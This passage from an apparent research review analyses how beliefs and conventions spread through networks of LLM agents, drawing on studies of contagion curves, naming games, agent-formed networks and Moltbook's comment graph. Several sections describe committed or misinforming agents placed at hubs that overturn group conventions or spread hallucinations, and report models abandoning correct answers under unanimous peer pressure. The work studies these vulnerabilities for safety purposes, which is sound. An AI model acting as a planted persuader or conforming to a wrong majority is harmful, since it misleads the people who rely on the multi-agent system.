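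| Response given to every agent | Average error, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Average curve, each degree counted once | 14.0 |
| Average curve, weighted by how many agents have each degree | 9.0 |
| Average curve, weighted by how many links lead to each degree | 7.6 |
| Curve for 155 contacts, applied to the fraction sharing | 34.0 |
| Curve for 155 contacts, applied to the number sharing | 45.1 |

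The curve for 155 contacts is used as a proxy for a measurement in one large group. It overestimates spread when applied to the fraction of an agent's contacts who have shared a post. Every post then spreads globally from five seeds, because one sharer among a few contacts is already a large fraction. The curve underestimates spread when applied to the number of sharers, stopping almost every cascade, because an agent with four contacts can never see a dozen sharers.

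The simple average fails mostly because of hubs. It counts each degree once, however many agents have it, so on the scale-free network agents with at least 10 contacts account for 94% of the average but only 11% of the population. The average agent in the calculation therefore shares almost as readily as a hub. As a result, the predicted tipping point for every post is at most 1% of agents as seeds, while the true tipping points are 4% to 13%.

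This makes the simple average rather easy to beat. For "Migration must be stopped" on the scale-free network, weighting by links cut the error from 36 points to 4. But no version of the average worked everywhere. For the gun-rights post on the same network, all three versions had an error of about 15 points.

### Why network statistics cannot correct the error

Baumann and Starnini also varied degree heterogeneity while keeping the mean degree fixed. They started with networks in which every agent had seven contacts, then moved links step by step towards agents that already had many. The simple average made no error on the original networks because every agent had the same degree. As κ rose from 7 to about 10.4, the error grew to between 17 and 30 percentage points, depending on the post.

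This trend mostly holds with a better average. The researchers tested four posts at four mean degrees. The error tended to rise with heterogeneity in 15 of the 16 cases when they weighted the average by links, but in only 11 when they weighted it by agents.

Baumann and Starnini found that the growing error could not be corrected using only a single measured curve and the network's mean degree and heterogeneity. They gave each post a number, g, for how far its response departs from a pure fraction rule. If the correction worked, dividing the error by g would give the same result for every post on a given network. The largest result was typically 2.1 times the smallest, although g barely differed between posts (0.13 to 0.15).

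The reason is that a cascade tests only part of the response. For small errors, they derived the approximation

error ≈ Σ W(m, k) × δF(m, k)

where δF is the difference between the true and averaged values of F. The weight W is large for the combinations of m and k that agents actually meet as the post spreads, and it grows sharply near a tipping point. Two posts can depart from the average by the same amount overall, but one may do so where the cascade often passes and the other where it rarely does.

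Averaging usually overestimates how contagious a post is, but on the sparse network it underestimated the final reach of the gun-rights post by up to 50 percentage points. A correction based on the network alone would therefore not be enough, because some posts need a higher forecast and others a lower one.

This result concerns errors in forecasts, not spread itself, but the tipping points support the same conclusion. When the response is known, degree heterogeneity helps predict what happens, but without the response it would not have been enough to identify the network on which the gun-rights post tips most easily.

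### Fractions, counts and clustering

In other recent experiments, researchers measure how agents respond to their peers and then assume how that response carries over to agents with different numbers of contacts. In *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents*, Banerjee and Moghaddas (2026) told agents how many of their ten peers had accepted a forecast of the next day's temperature in Boston, then asked whether they accepted it too. Agents running a version of Mistral 7B became more likely than not to accept the forecast at 2.1 peers for a plausible temperature, 5.2 for a borderline one and 9.9 for an implausible one.

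Content therefore mattered a great deal even with ten contacts. Baumann and Starnini found little difference between posts at high degree, but they compared only four political slogans, none of them absurd. They might have found a larger difference with a wider range of claims.

To simulate a network of 30 agents, Banerjee and Moghaddas converted the share of each agent's contacts who were convinced into a number out of ten, so an agent with half of its contacts convinced was told that five of ten peers were. This assumes that only the fraction of convinced contacts matters, a rule that failed in Baumann and Starnini's tests. *The amplifier effect of artificial agents in social contagion* (2025) also uses a fraction rule, with thresholds estimated from choice experiments. The assumption probably caused little error in the 30-agent networks, since their clustering implies about six contacts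 per agent, with no large hubs. It would be riskier in a scale-free network, where a few agents have far more contacts than the rest.

In these simulations, a claim close to its tipping point reached 67% of agents on clustered networks and 43% on random networks with the same mean degree. With the Mistral model, the figures were 83% and 65%. A calculation based on degrees alone would predict little or no difference. The result fits the narrow conditions under which Wan and colleagues found that clustering helps a belief spread, because acceptance rose from nearly 0 to nearly 1 as more peers agreed.

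In *Physics of Agents*, El, Paeng and colleagues (2026) modelled influence using the number of contacts holding each opinion instead of the fraction. Groups of 32 agents discussed maths problems or political statements for eight rounds, sending each other an opinion and a reason. Links were either friendly or unfriendly, and agents received the two kinds of message separately. In the fitted model, each friendly contact pulls an agent towards the contact's opinion by a fixed amount, and each unfriendly contact pushes it away from the contact's opinion by a smaller amount. Six friendly contacts in favour and four against therefore have the same effect as 51 in favour and 49 against.

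They fitted this response on random networks and tested it on new questions and three new kinds of network, two of them lattices. For GPT-4o-mini, it predicted later opinions from the starting opinions alone with 73% to 89% accuracy on political statements and 60% to 81% on maths. Guessing would score 50%. A version in which everyone responded to the group's average opinion scored 62% to 63% on political statements and 57% to 61% on maths.

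Including the links therefore improved the model's predictions on networks outside the fitting data. Few studies of agents have tested predictions on such networks. However, the version without links also lacked information about who was friendly, so the comparison does not show how much of the improvement came from the network's shape. The model also predicted well for a group of 64 agents running GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, with 70% accuracy on political statements and 67% on maths.

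### Memory, arguments and senders

Baumann and Starnini's results come from one small model, one prompt and four posts. Their networks are synthetic and have little clustering. They choose seeds at random, although the same theory predicts that hubs would be more effective. Their agents see only the post and two numbers. Evidence is mixed on whether people's sharing varies similarly with their number of contacts.

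The formula for repeated exposure treats each answer as independent, so it would not hold for an agent with a memory. An agent that remembers refusing a post twice may be more likely to refuse again. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) dealt with memory by measuring the response for every possible recent history. Their agents met in random pairs and earned points for choosing the same word. Simulations based on the measured responses closely matched runs with the models themselves.

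The method works because the game has only two words and a short memory. Each remembered meeting has four possible combinations of words, so each added meeting quadruples the number of histories. The histories can't be ignored, because four models had almost no initial preference between "her" and "his", yet groups running two of them settled on "her" and groups running the other two settled on "his".

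Agents in working systems also read each other's arguments. In *Peer Influence across Heterogeneous AI Models*, Laustsen, Petersen and colleagues (2026) studied pairs of agents that disagreed about whether a text was sarcastic, whether its sentiment was positive, or whether the answer to a common-sense question was yes. One agent then saw the other's answer and explanation and decided again. The influence score is the average increase in the probability that this agent gives the other's answer, and it ranges from 0 (no effect) to 1 (a complete change of mind).

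Average scores varied about twice as much between receiving models (standard deviation 0.19) as between sending models (0.10). Google's Gemma 3 27B was the most easily swayed, even though it almost always gave the same answer when asked alone, so confidence in isolation was a poor predictor of resistance. The differences between receivers support measuring each model's response separately in a mixed network, though some pairs behaved differently from what either model's average would suggest.

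To separate the effect of the arguments from the effect of the sender, Laustsen and colleagues swapped the two agents' answers and explanations in the prompt, so that each model saw its own presented as the other's and the other's as its own. The swap lowered the influence on Llama 3.3 70B from 0.58 to 0.43 and raised the influence on OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b from 0.11 to 0.39, so the sender was not all that mattered. Both models leaned more towards the answers and explanations that gpt-oss-20b had written, whoever appeared to have sent them.

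Baumann and Starnini cite this study as evidence that arguments can sway an agent more than the sender's identity. But the study tested only one pair of models, on sarcasm, and "identity" means only whether the text appears as the agent's own or the other agent's. The explanations by gpt-oss-20b were also much longer, averaging 23 words against the other model's 7, so the models may have responded to length as well as to reasoning.

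Removing explanations can make an agent easier to persuade. When Laustsen and colleagues removed both sides' explanations and left only the answers, Llama's influence on Qwen2.5 72B rose from 0.13 to 0.53. Having reasons for its own answer may have helped Qwen keep it.

When peers give no arguments, their identity can strongly affect whether a model adopts their answer. Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, gave 12 open-weight models questions with one correct answer and showed them seven peers who all chose the same wrong one. The models switched to the wrong answer 13.3% of the time when the peers had no group label, 16.7% when the peers belonged to the model's own group, and 7.6% when they belonged to another. With the meaningless labels "Group Blue" and "Group Green", the rate for peers from the other group fell to 4.2%.

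In all of these cases, all seven contacts gave the wrong answer, so the rate would be the same for each if it depended only on m and k. Asking the models to reason step by step halved the rate for unlabelled peers to 6.7% and removed most of the differences between groups.

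## Committed minorities at hubs and at the edge

Baumann and Starnini chose their seeds at random, so their simulations do not show how much a seed's position matters in a large network. Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*. They placed committed agents, which never change their answer, at the hubs, at random positions or among the agents with the fewest links. They found the critical mass, the smallest share of committed agents that overturns what the rest agree on.

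The other agents in this experiment agree on a convention, namely which of two words to use. A convention is neither true nor false, and it works as long as everyone follows the same one. The experiment therefore tests how network position affects a group's choice, and applying its results to false claims requires some care.

### The naming game

In the naming game that Flint and colleagues studied, two linked agents meet and each picks one of two words. They gain points if their words match and lose a smaller number if they don't. Each agent remembers the words that it and its partners picked in its last five meetings. The game doesn't reward agreement across the whole group, but groups usually settle on one word.

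Because querying a model at every meeting would be far too expensive with 100,000 agents, Passaro and colleagues used policies that Flint and colleagues had extracted from four models: Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o, Alibaba's QwQ-32B and Microsoft's Phi-4. A policy is a table that gives the probability of each word for every possible memory. With up to five remembered meetings, an agent can have 1 + 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 + 1,024 = 1,365 different memories. At each meeting, a simulated agent looks up its memory in the table and draws a word.

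The eleven word pairs came from a benchmark of social stereotypes and included "she" and "he", "young" and "old", and "tall" and "short". The models often favour one word of a pair. Passaro and colleagues call a convention strong if a group prefers it when every agent can meet every other, and they call the alternative weak. They tested how easily committed agents could overturn each.

### Four networks and a search by halves

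The table describes the four networks of 10,000 agents each, the size used in all the tests with committed agents. The values of κ for the unequal and near-equal networks follow from the rules used to generate those networks.

| Network | Links per agent | Mean degree | Degree heterogeneity κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 9,999 | 9,999 | 9,999 |
| Unequal | 4 to 100 | 8.64 | About 19 |
| Near-equal | At least 4, and 4 or 5 for 84% of agents | 4.76 | About 5 |
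| Four-link | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The share of agents with degree k falls off as k⁻²·⁵ in the unequal network and as k⁻⁵ in the near-equal network, where large hubs are very rare. Apart from these degrees, the links are random, so there is almost no clustering.

Each simulation began with every ordinary agent remembering five meetings in which both participants had used the established word. The committed agents always used the other word. Passaro and colleagues ran 200 simulations for each share of committed agents and counted how often the group switched.

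They found the critical mass by bisection, which tests the middle of a range, keeps the half where the chance of a switch crosses 50%, and repeats. After seven halvings, a range of 0% to 100% is less than one percentage point wide.

### One-sixth as many agents at the hubs

The table shows the median critical mass over all models, word pairs and directions, and the share of the network's link ends that the committed agents hold at that mass. Each link has one end at each agent it joins, so an agent with 50 links holds 50 link ends.

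| Position of committed agents | Unequal: share of agents | Unequal: share of link ends | Near-equal: share of agents | Near-equal: share of link ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hubs | 2.6% | 16.2% | 6.4% | 12.5% |
| Random | 16.0% | 16.0% | 12.8% | 12.8% |
| Lowest degrees | 34.9% | 16.5% | 15.4% | 12.9% |

On the unequal network, 260 committed agents at the hubs typically had the same effect as 1,600 placed at random or 3,490 at the nodes with the fewest links. Position mattered less on the near-equal network, where the best-connected agents have fewer extra links.

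Passaro and colleagues report only the shares of agents. The shares of link ends can be calculated from the degree distributions as

share of link ends = (sum of the committed agents' degrees) / (N × ⟨k⟩)

where N is the number of agents and ⟨k⟩ is the mean degree. For example, the 2.5% of agents with at least 36 links on the unequal network have 54.8 links on average. They therefore hold 0.025 × 54.8/8.64, or about 16%, of all link ends.

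On each network, this share is almost the same for all three positions, probably because the simulation picks a random link for each meeting. An ordinary agent's chance of meeting a committed partner is therefore roughly the committed agents' share of link ends. A few committed hubs can produce as many of these meetings as many poorly connected committed agents.

The match is less exact than it appears in the table. The bisection has a resolution of about one percentage point, so the hub figure could be 3.1% instead of 2.6%, which would raise its share of link ends to 18%. Individual cases also vary more than the medians. For one direction of QwQ's "wife" and "husband" on the unequal network, the critical mass holds 29% of link ends when placed at the hubs, 22% at random positions and 19% at the lowest-degree positions.

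However, the order of the three positions never reversed. In every condition on both networks, overturning a convention took the fewest committed agents when they were at the hubs and the most when they were at the lowest-degree nodes, allowing for ties. Most of the ties involved Llama's weak conventions, several of which were overturned by between 1 and 32 committed agents out of 10,000, numbers too small for the bisection to resolve.

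### Why the type of network predicted less

Passaro and colleagues also compared whole networks, placing the committed agents at random. They expected the critical mass to be lowest on the four-link network and to rise through the near-equal and unequal networks to the complete graph. The table gives the median critical mass for each model and direction.

| Model | Convention to overturn | Four-link | Near-equal | Unequal | Complete |
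|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Strong | 12.2% | 13.4% | 15.4% | 16.6% |
| GPT-4o | Weak | 5.1% | 6.4% | 9.0% | 10.2% |
| Phi-4 | Strong | 12.8% | 14.7% | 21.1% | 28.8% |
| Phi-4 | Weak | 10.2% | 12.2% | 18.6% | 26.2% |
| QwQ-32B | Strong | 42.2% | 37.8% | 37.1% | 43.5% |
| QwQ-32B | Weak | 7.0% | 8.3% | 14.1% | 23.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Strong | 30.7% | 28.2% | 25.6% | 23.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Weak | 0.3% | 0.2% | 0.1% | 0.2% |

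Statistical tests supported the expected order in five of the eight combinations: strong and weak conventions for both GPT-4o and Phi-4, and weak conventions for QwQ. QwQ's strong conventions showed no clear trend. The network made no significant difference to Llama's weak conventions, and the order reversed for its strong ones.

Because of these differences, a safety test on the complete graph would overstate the critical mass for strong conventions on the four-link network by a factor of more than two with Phi-4, and understate it with Llama. Earlier work had measured the critical mass only in groups where every agent could meet every other. That work began with *The Dynamics of Social Conventions in LLM populations* (2024), which reported critical masses from 2% to 67%, depending on the model.

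The share of link ends helps explain why position was the more reliable predictor. In any network, randomly placed agents hold a share of link ends about equal to their share of the population. If only that share mattered, the four networks would have nearly the same critical mass. The differences between them must therefore come mostly from something else, probably how agents influence the same few contacts over time, which depends on the model.

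The order of the three positions was easier to predict than the order of the four networks. The positions included both extremes of degree, while two of the networks had very similar mean degrees. A random guess also has a one-in-six chance of ordering three positions correctly, but only a one-in-24 chance with four networks. Still, luck cannot explain why the predicted order of positions held for every model on two networks. It held even for Llama's strong conventions, where the expected order of networks was exactly wrong.

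The result does not favour network measures over labels in general. Density, mean degree and κ rank the four networks in the same order as the types do, so they fail in the same three combinations. Only an individual agent's degree generalized, and it cannot distinguish agents in the complete or four-link networks, where every agent has the same degree.

The network occasionally determined which word won even without committed agents. In 40 of the 42 combinations of model and word pair that always reached agreement, the same word won most runs on every network. Both exceptions were with GPT-4o. With 100,000 agents, "she" won every run on the complete graph, while "he" won every run on the four-link network. "Tall" won at least 99.5% of runs on the complete graph, but "short" won at least 94.5% on the four-link network.

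### Reshuffling the partners

Degree determines how often an agent meets others. A fixed network also makes an agent meet the same partners repeatedly, which can make their memories similar. To separate these effects, Passaro and colleagues ran a control in which every agent kept its degree but the program redrew all the links before each meeting. Any effect that remains in this control comes from degree alone, while one that disappears depends on agents keeping the same neighbours.

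They used the control to study how agreement forms and did not repeat the tests with committed agents, so the control supports the explanation based on link ends only indirectly.

Each round has as many meetings as there are agents. On the unequal network, an agent with k links takes part in an average of 2k/⟨k⟩ meetings per round, which is about 0.9 for an agent with four links and 23 for one with 100. Hubs should therefore learn the emerging convention sooner.

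Hubs reached a given rate of successful meetings before low-degree agents in 109 of 115 comparisons, but their lead was small. In a typical comparison, low-degree agents needed about 1.5 times as many rounds as hubs, although hubs needed 8.4 times as many meetings of their own. A hub's extra experience is of limited use while its partners are undecided, because a meeting succeeds only if both agents pick the same word.

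Reshuffling hardly changed this lead at a success rate of 80%, so degree alone accounts for it. At 60%, when the population was still divided, reshuffling increased the lead in 34 of 38 comparisons. It typically delayed the low-degree agents by 15% and the hubs by 4%. An agent with four lasting contacts can agree with them early, even if the rest of the population uses another word. It loses this advantage when its partners keep changing.

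The control gave the opposite result for two of Llama's word pairs, which never reached agreement on a complete graph of 1,000 or more agents. For "young" and "old", every run on the four-link and near-equal networks reached agreement, even with 100,000 agents. On the unequal network, only 7% of runs reached agreement with 1,000 agents, and none did with more. When Passaro and colleagues reshuffled the partners, no run reached agreement on the four-link or near-equal network.

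Lasting neighbourhoods are therefore necessary for this effect but do not guarantee it. With the other pair, "more" and "less", only 10% of runs reached agreement on the four-link network with 1,000 agents, and none did in larger populations or on the other networks.

### Density and the speed of agreement

For GPT-4o, QwQ and Phi-4, denser networks generally reached agreement faster. The complete graph was fastest, followed by the unequal, near-equal and four-link networks. This order held at all four population sizes, from 1,000 to 100,000 agents, and under two rules for choosing who meets whom. Every network had the same number of meetings per round, so the differences in speed were not due to some networks exchanging more messages per round.

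Passaro and colleagues then gave each agent more links, keeping the number equal across agents. With four links each, QwQ's agents took between 1.3 and 12.2 times as long to agree as on the complete graph, depending on the word pair. With 16 links, they took at most 1.8 times as long, and with 256 links at most 1.05 times. A small fraction of the complete graph's links was therefore enough to provide most of its speed advantage.

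Agreement on sparse networks seems to be slow because agents keep the same neighbours rather than because they have few links. Groups of neighbours that settle on different words early have to overcome their disagreement later. In theory, a large four-link network with reshuffled partners behaves exactly like a complete graph. In simulations on the unequal network, reshuffling sped up agreement in 31 of 42 cases and slowed it in three, and the ten slowest cases became 45% faster.

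Llama again behaved differently. Of its nine word pairs that reached agreement on the complete graph, eight did not follow the usual order. For two, the complete graph was fastest and the other networks showed no clear difference. For three, the network made no measurable difference, and for the other three, the order reversed completely.

Density can even have opposite effects within one model. When 200 Llama agents chose between "young" and "old", they took an average of 51 rounds to agree with four links each and 2,160 rounds on the complete graph. Density would have been a misleading predictor for this pair, although it predicted well for every word pair in three other models.

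### Sixteen agents with three links each

Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2026), in *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus*, ran a similar game without committed agents on eight networks of sixteen agents, where every agent had a degree of three. The agents all used Gemini 2.0 Flash and chose among ten letters. The 432 runs tested memory lengths of two, five and ten meetings.

The results confirm that a network's type can be an unreliable predictor. The researchers classed four networks as decentralized, with shorter distances and less clustering, and four as centralized. They measured how many rounds each group took to settle, with one meeting per round. A group has settled when the number of letters in use stops changing much, even if several remain.

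| Memory | Decentralized: rounds to settle | Centralized: rounds to settle |
|---|---|---|
| 2 meetings | 419 | 926 |
| 5 meetings | 482 | 284 |
| 10 meetings | 615 | 190 |

Decentralized networks settled faster than centralized ones with the shortest memory, but more slowly with the two longer memories. Centralized networks kept more letters in use at every memory length, even when they settled faster, because separate neighbourhoods settled on different letters.

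Passaro and colleagues gave all their agents a memory of five meetings, so the ranking of their networks might also change with shorter or longer memories. This matters for real agents because their developers can choose how much of a conversation to keep.

An agent's position was a more consistent predictor here too. Within each of the eight networks, agents with higher betweenness had a lower rate of successful meetings. Agents with more clustered contacts had a higher rate in all six networks where clustering varied between agents. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert suggest that an agent between two neighbourhoods receives conflicting signals, and that a longer memory retains more of them.

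This is compatible with the early success of hubs on the unequal network because the two experiments concern different kinds of centrality. A hub has more meetings than other agents. In the 16-agent networks, every agent has the same expected number of meetings, so an agent with high betweenness gets conflicting information without extra experience. Predicting which agents coordinate well therefore requires specifying the kind of centrality.

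Clustering and distance are again hard to separate when comparing whole networks, since average clustering and closeness have a correlation of −0.93 across the eight networks, even though degree is constant. Comparing agents within each network is more informative because it holds the network's averages fixed.

Both experiments leave out features that could change the critical mass. Passaro and colleagues allowed only two words. They cite *Indirect tipping*, a September 2026 paper by Flint and others, for evidence that a larger set of conventions lets a group move from one to another indirectly and changes how difficult an attack is. For example, a group that resists a direct switch from A to C might switch to B first and then to C. A critical mass measured with two words could then be wrong for a larger set.

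Group size is another limit, because committed agents appeared only in populations of 10,000, while many working systems have fewer than ten. In the naming game without committed agents, larger groups have more predictable outcomes. According to NERDS (2026), a research group at the IT University of Copenhagen, the group size at which the winning word becomes practically certain ranges from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. A small group may therefore switch by chance with fewer committed agents than the critical mass, or resist a larger number.

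### What carries over to false claims

An agent in the naming game earns points by using the same word as its partner, so following others is the right strategy. On a factual question, following others helps only if they are right. The naming game therefore probably exaggerates how readily agents give up an answer they have good reason to believe.

Agents that know the correct answer may also influence others more. In the maths discussions that El and colleagues studied, these agents influenced the others most. Two agents with the same degree could then differ in influence, and the share of link ends held by misinformed agents would overstate their effect.

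The difference between strong and weak conventions suggests how large such an effect could be. On the complete graph, overturning the strong convention took more committed agents than overturning the weak one in 34 of 44 cases. One of the widest gaps was for QwQ's choice between "gay" and "straight". With committed agents placed at random, one direction required 99.2% of agents to be committed and the other only 1.3%, on all four networks. If a model is strongly biased against a false claim, the network's shape may matter just as little.

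Some of Llama's conventions collapsed without any committed agents. Groups that started in full agreement on "short" switched to "tall" on every network. Similarly, a group that starts with a false answer might correct itself if the model strongly favors the true one. This is only an analogy, because a model's preference between two words does not depend on evidence.

Models can also yield to a majority when they know the correct answer. *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion* (Dolan, 2026) describes models that passed a simple visual test alone but gave wrong answers under pressure from a majority. Soffer and colleagues found that models sometimes abandoned correct answers when seven peers unanimously gave a wrong one.

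An opinion model that allows different degrees of commitment may suit false claims better. idw's *When Stubbornness Becomes a Security Problem* (2026) describes work at the German research centre CISPA that applies the Friedkin-Johnsen model to language-model agents. In this model, each agent's new opinion is a weighted average of its own initial opinion and its contacts' current opinions. The researchers found that the model described their agents' discussions surprisingly well. A persistent agent's success depended on its stubbornness, its connections and how willing the others were to change their minds.

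A committed agent is the extreme case, since it puts all its weight on its initial opinion. If the others put no weight on theirs, a single committed agent will eventually persuade everyone in a connected network, wherever it sits. If they put some weight on their initial opinions, its influence is limited and its position affects how far the others move. Unlike the naming game, this model has no tipping point, because opinions change in proportion to the influences on them.

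The advantage of hubs should carry over most directly to systems where agents hear from one contact at a time and respond the same way regardless of degree. It is less certain where an agent reads all its contacts' answers together. Baumann and Starnini found that responses change with degree in that setting. In NetSafe, moving the misinforming agent away from the hub of the star network raised accuracy by only two points.

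## Networks that agents form themselves

Passaro and colleagues decided in advance which agents would be hubs. On an open platform, an agent may become a hub because it arrived early, because others find it useful or because it argues well. The network then partly results from how agents influence one another, which makes it harder to tell whether an agent's position causes its claims to spread.

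### How agents gain partners

In *Emergence of Preferential Attachment and Glass-Ceiling Effects in Autonomous Networks of LLMs*, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026) let agents decide how much to hear from one another. The agents answered questions or held debates. The evidence for each question came in five snippets, and each agent received only one, so the agents had to exchange information.

A network begins with four unlinked agents of two types, two of each. The types differ in model, such as GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, or in role, such as explainer and verifier. The network then grows for 100 steps, with three meetings per step. In about a quarter of the steps, a new agent approaches existing ones, and in another quarter, existing agents approach a new one. In the rest, existing agents approach each other.

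At each meeting, one agent writes a paragraph to persuade the other to collaborate. If the other agent accepts, it decides how much text, how many rounds of conversation and how much reasoning effort to grant, and these amounts set the strength of the link.

The agents do not control whom they meet. A program arranges the meetings and favours whichever type already has more communication. With the default settings, the chance that an approach to an existing agent goes to a given type is roughly

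0.1 + 0.8 × (that type's share of all incoming communication)

A type that receives 70% of the communication therefore gets about 66% of these approaches, even if both types have the same number of agents. Part of the rich-get-richer pattern comes from this rule rather than the agents' decisions. Within a type, the program picks agents at random, so an individual hub gets no extra approaches.

The resulting degrees are more unequal than in an Erdős–Rényi network, with a few highly connected agents. The paper's abstract gives the number of agents as 100, but the default settings produce about 54, too few to establish that the degrees follow a power law. The inequality could also arise without a preference for popular agents, because agents that join early have more chances to gain links. A growing network therefore becomes more unequal than an Erdős–Rényi one even if agents choose partners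 at random.

### Capable agents at the margins

Zhang and Krishnamurthy measure an agent type's influence as the communication it sends divided by the communication it receives. Stronger models generally had more influence than weaker ones from the same family, but an agent's role could matter more than its model. Explainers had more influence than verifiers, and debaters arguing for a position had more than their opponents, even when the verifiers and opponents ran on a stronger model. The researchers call this a glass-ceiling effect because capable agents remain peripheral.

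This ratio doesn't measure reach, because an agent that sends two units of communication and receives one scores the same as an agent that sends 20 and receives 10. The prompt tells the receiving agent the sender's role and model name, so GPT-4.1 may have gained some of its influence from its name.

A mean-field model, which tracks the average behaviour of each type instead of every agent, predicted the types' shares of communication fairly well, with an average relative error of about 10% for the two GPT models and 11% for two Gemini models. It predicts which types become prominent but doesn't predict how far a false claim spreads.

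### Five rounds on a fixed network

To study how misinformation spreads, Zhang and Krishnamurthy let a network form, then stopped it from changing and ran it for five rounds. Every agent ran on Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash and, in each round, received information from all the agents with links to it. The researchers recorded the fraction of agents that answered correctly and the fraction that hallucinated, averaged over 50 questions.

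Correct answers became more common over the five rounds when the prominent agents were reliable, and hallucinations became more common when they were not. The paper also reports that hallucinations from central agents reached more of the network than those from peripheral agents, which often stayed contained. It charts the fractions for each round but doesn't state their values.

The caption of that chart and the main text also differ on what its two panels show. According to the caption, one panel shows networks whose prominent agents are reliable and the other shows networks whose prominent agents are unreliable. According to the main text, one shows the spread of hallucinations and the other the spread of truthful evidence. So it is unclear whether the researchers moved the same claim between central and peripheral agents or compared different networks. Only the first design would isolate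 the effect of position.

They also weakened the links from the favoured role to the other role. The share of correct answers rose modestly when the favoured agents were less reliable and fell when they were more reliable. This is better evidence that the links matter, because the researchers changed them deliberately. However, weakening the links also reduces how much information some agents receive, so the effect may not come from inequality alone.

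### A model of truth and error

In *Collaborative QA using Interacting LLMs*, Jain, Krishnamurthy and Zhang (2025) generated the networks they studied, which makes it easier to vary which agents occupy the hubs. Their mean-field model describes how agents move between correct, hallucinated and "don't know" answers.

In the simplest version, an agent is either right or wrong. Suppose that a wrong agent that hears from l others has a chance A of becoming right at each update, and a right one has a chance B of becoming wrong. The share of right agents stops changing when the two movements balance, at

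ρ = A/(A + B)

If A is 0.3 and B is 0.1, for example, 75% of agents end up right.

Both chances depend on what the agents hear. If θ is the probability that a randomly chosen link comes from a right agent, it must satisfy

θ = Σ m Q(l, m) ρₗ(θ) / Σ m Q(l, m)

Here Q(l, m) is the share of agents that hear from l others and write to m others. Each agent counts m times because it is the source of m links. As in Baumann and Starnini's calculation, the unknown quantity appears on both sides of the equation.

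The factor m, which appears to give hubs more weight, often cancels out of the formula. The chances A and B depend on how many agents an agent hears from, not on how many it writes to. If these two numbers are unrelated, as they nearly are in the main experiments, where each agent's readers are chosen at random, the formula reduces to the plain average of ρₗ over all agents. The model therefore predicts no benefit from giving some agents many more readers than others. It also leaves out which agents hold the correct documents, so the evidence about hubs has to come from the experiments.

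Jain and colleagues tested the model on 100 agents running Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. They fitted it to the first 150 interactions and compared its curve with the observed share of agents that were right. The correlation averaged 0.93. The test shows that early exchanges can help predict the later course of the same run, but not that the model can predict the outcome on a new network.

### Hubs that spread both truth and error

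In the main experiments, 100 agents running Llama 3.1 8B exchanged answers for ten rounds. They could choose a correct answer, a false one or "I don't know". At least 35% of them had a document containing the correct answer, and the others received documents at random.

More agents ended up right when the correct documents went to influential agents, meaning those with the most links, those at the start of a chain, or those near the root of a tree. Giving the documents to less influential agents changed the result little. In networks that mixed 8-billion-parameter and 3-billion-parameter models, more agents ended up right when the larger models had more links.

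Jain and colleagues also conclude that networks with a power-law degree distribution spread facts better than Erdős–Rényi networks. This claim has less support. The caption of the chart they cite describes a different result, the effect of changing the power law's exponent. They also don't state how many links the Erdős–Rényi networks had. Under their default rule, an agent in a power-law network writes to about 1.5 others on average, and roughly a fifth of agents hear from nobody. If the Erdős–Rényi networks were denser or sparser than this, the difference in spread could be due to the number of links rather than the presence of hubs.

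Results also varied more in the power-law networks than in chains and trees when the documents were assigned at random. Hubs could explain this. Suppose each of 100 agents independently has a 65% chance of being right. If they all keep their answers, the share of right answers will usually be within about five points of 65%. If they all copy one hub, the average over many questions is still 65%, but on each question either everyone is right or everyone is wrong.

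A hub's centrality can predict how many agents will adopt its answer, but not whether that answer is correct. The same hub speeds up correction when it has good evidence and spreads error when it does not. Similarly, committed agents at hubs could overturn either of two conventions.

The messages sent over the links also affect the outcome. The table shows the final percentage of agents that were right under different limits on message length, measured in tokens (words or parts of words).

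| Questions about | Answer only | 50 tokens | 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| News events | 58.9 ± 41.2 | 62.3 ± 4.3 | 65.6 ± 4.7 |
| Books | 53.7 ± 41.5 | 63.1 ± 4.7 | 69.7 ± 4.6 |
| Facts that changed after the model's training | 45.8 ± 41.2 | 51.0 ± 32.1 | 53.9 ± 32.7 |

If the ± values are standard deviations, the answer-only networks usually ended with either most agents right or most agents wrong. Adding a short explanation raised the average by only 3 to 9 points but made the results on news and books much more consistent. Degree and centrality would not reflect this difference, because they don't depend on how much text a link carries.

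### The structure of Moltbook

Moltbook, which opened on 28 January 2026, is a Reddit-like forum where AI agents post, comment and vote. People register the agents and write their instructions, but are otherwise only supposed to watch. Two early analyses built networks from the comments. *Let There Be Claws* (Price, AlMuhanna and colleagues, 2026) covered the first 12 days, and *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) used a larger set of posts from the first week.

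| | Price and colleagues | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Posts collected | 20,040 | 122,438 |
| A link records | Comments on posts | Comments on posts and replies to comments |
| Agents in the network | 14,067 | 22,021 |
| Links that run both ways | 1.0% | 12.9% |
| Agents commenting on the account eudaemon_0 | 423 | 1,244 |

Links are very unevenly distributed in both networks. In the larger one, agents have an average of 19 links but a median of five, and one agent has 16,879. That agent is probably a prolific commenter, since even eudaemon_0, the most influential account by Li and colleagues' measure, received comments from only 1,244 others.

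The two estimates of reciprocity, the share of links that run both ways, differ by a factor of 13. Different definitions of a link could explain much of the gap. When an agent replies to a comment on its own post, Li and colleagues count a link in each direction, while Price and colleagues count only the original comment. The larger network has about 13,500 pairs of agents linked both ways, and the 19,580 replies in the data could account for most of them. Price and colleagues also collected at most 100 comments per post, which could have left out some two-way links.

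Li and colleagues report a clustering of 0.542, about 670 times as high as in a random network of the same size and density. They interpret this as evidence of tight local neighbourhoods, but a few prolific commenters could produce much of the clustering. For example, an agent might have five contacts, one of which is linked to three-quarters of the network. That contact belongs to four of the ten possible pairs among the five. If three of those four pairs are linked, the agent has a clustering of 0.3, even if no other pair is linked. A fairer comparison would use a random network in which every agent keeps its number of links.

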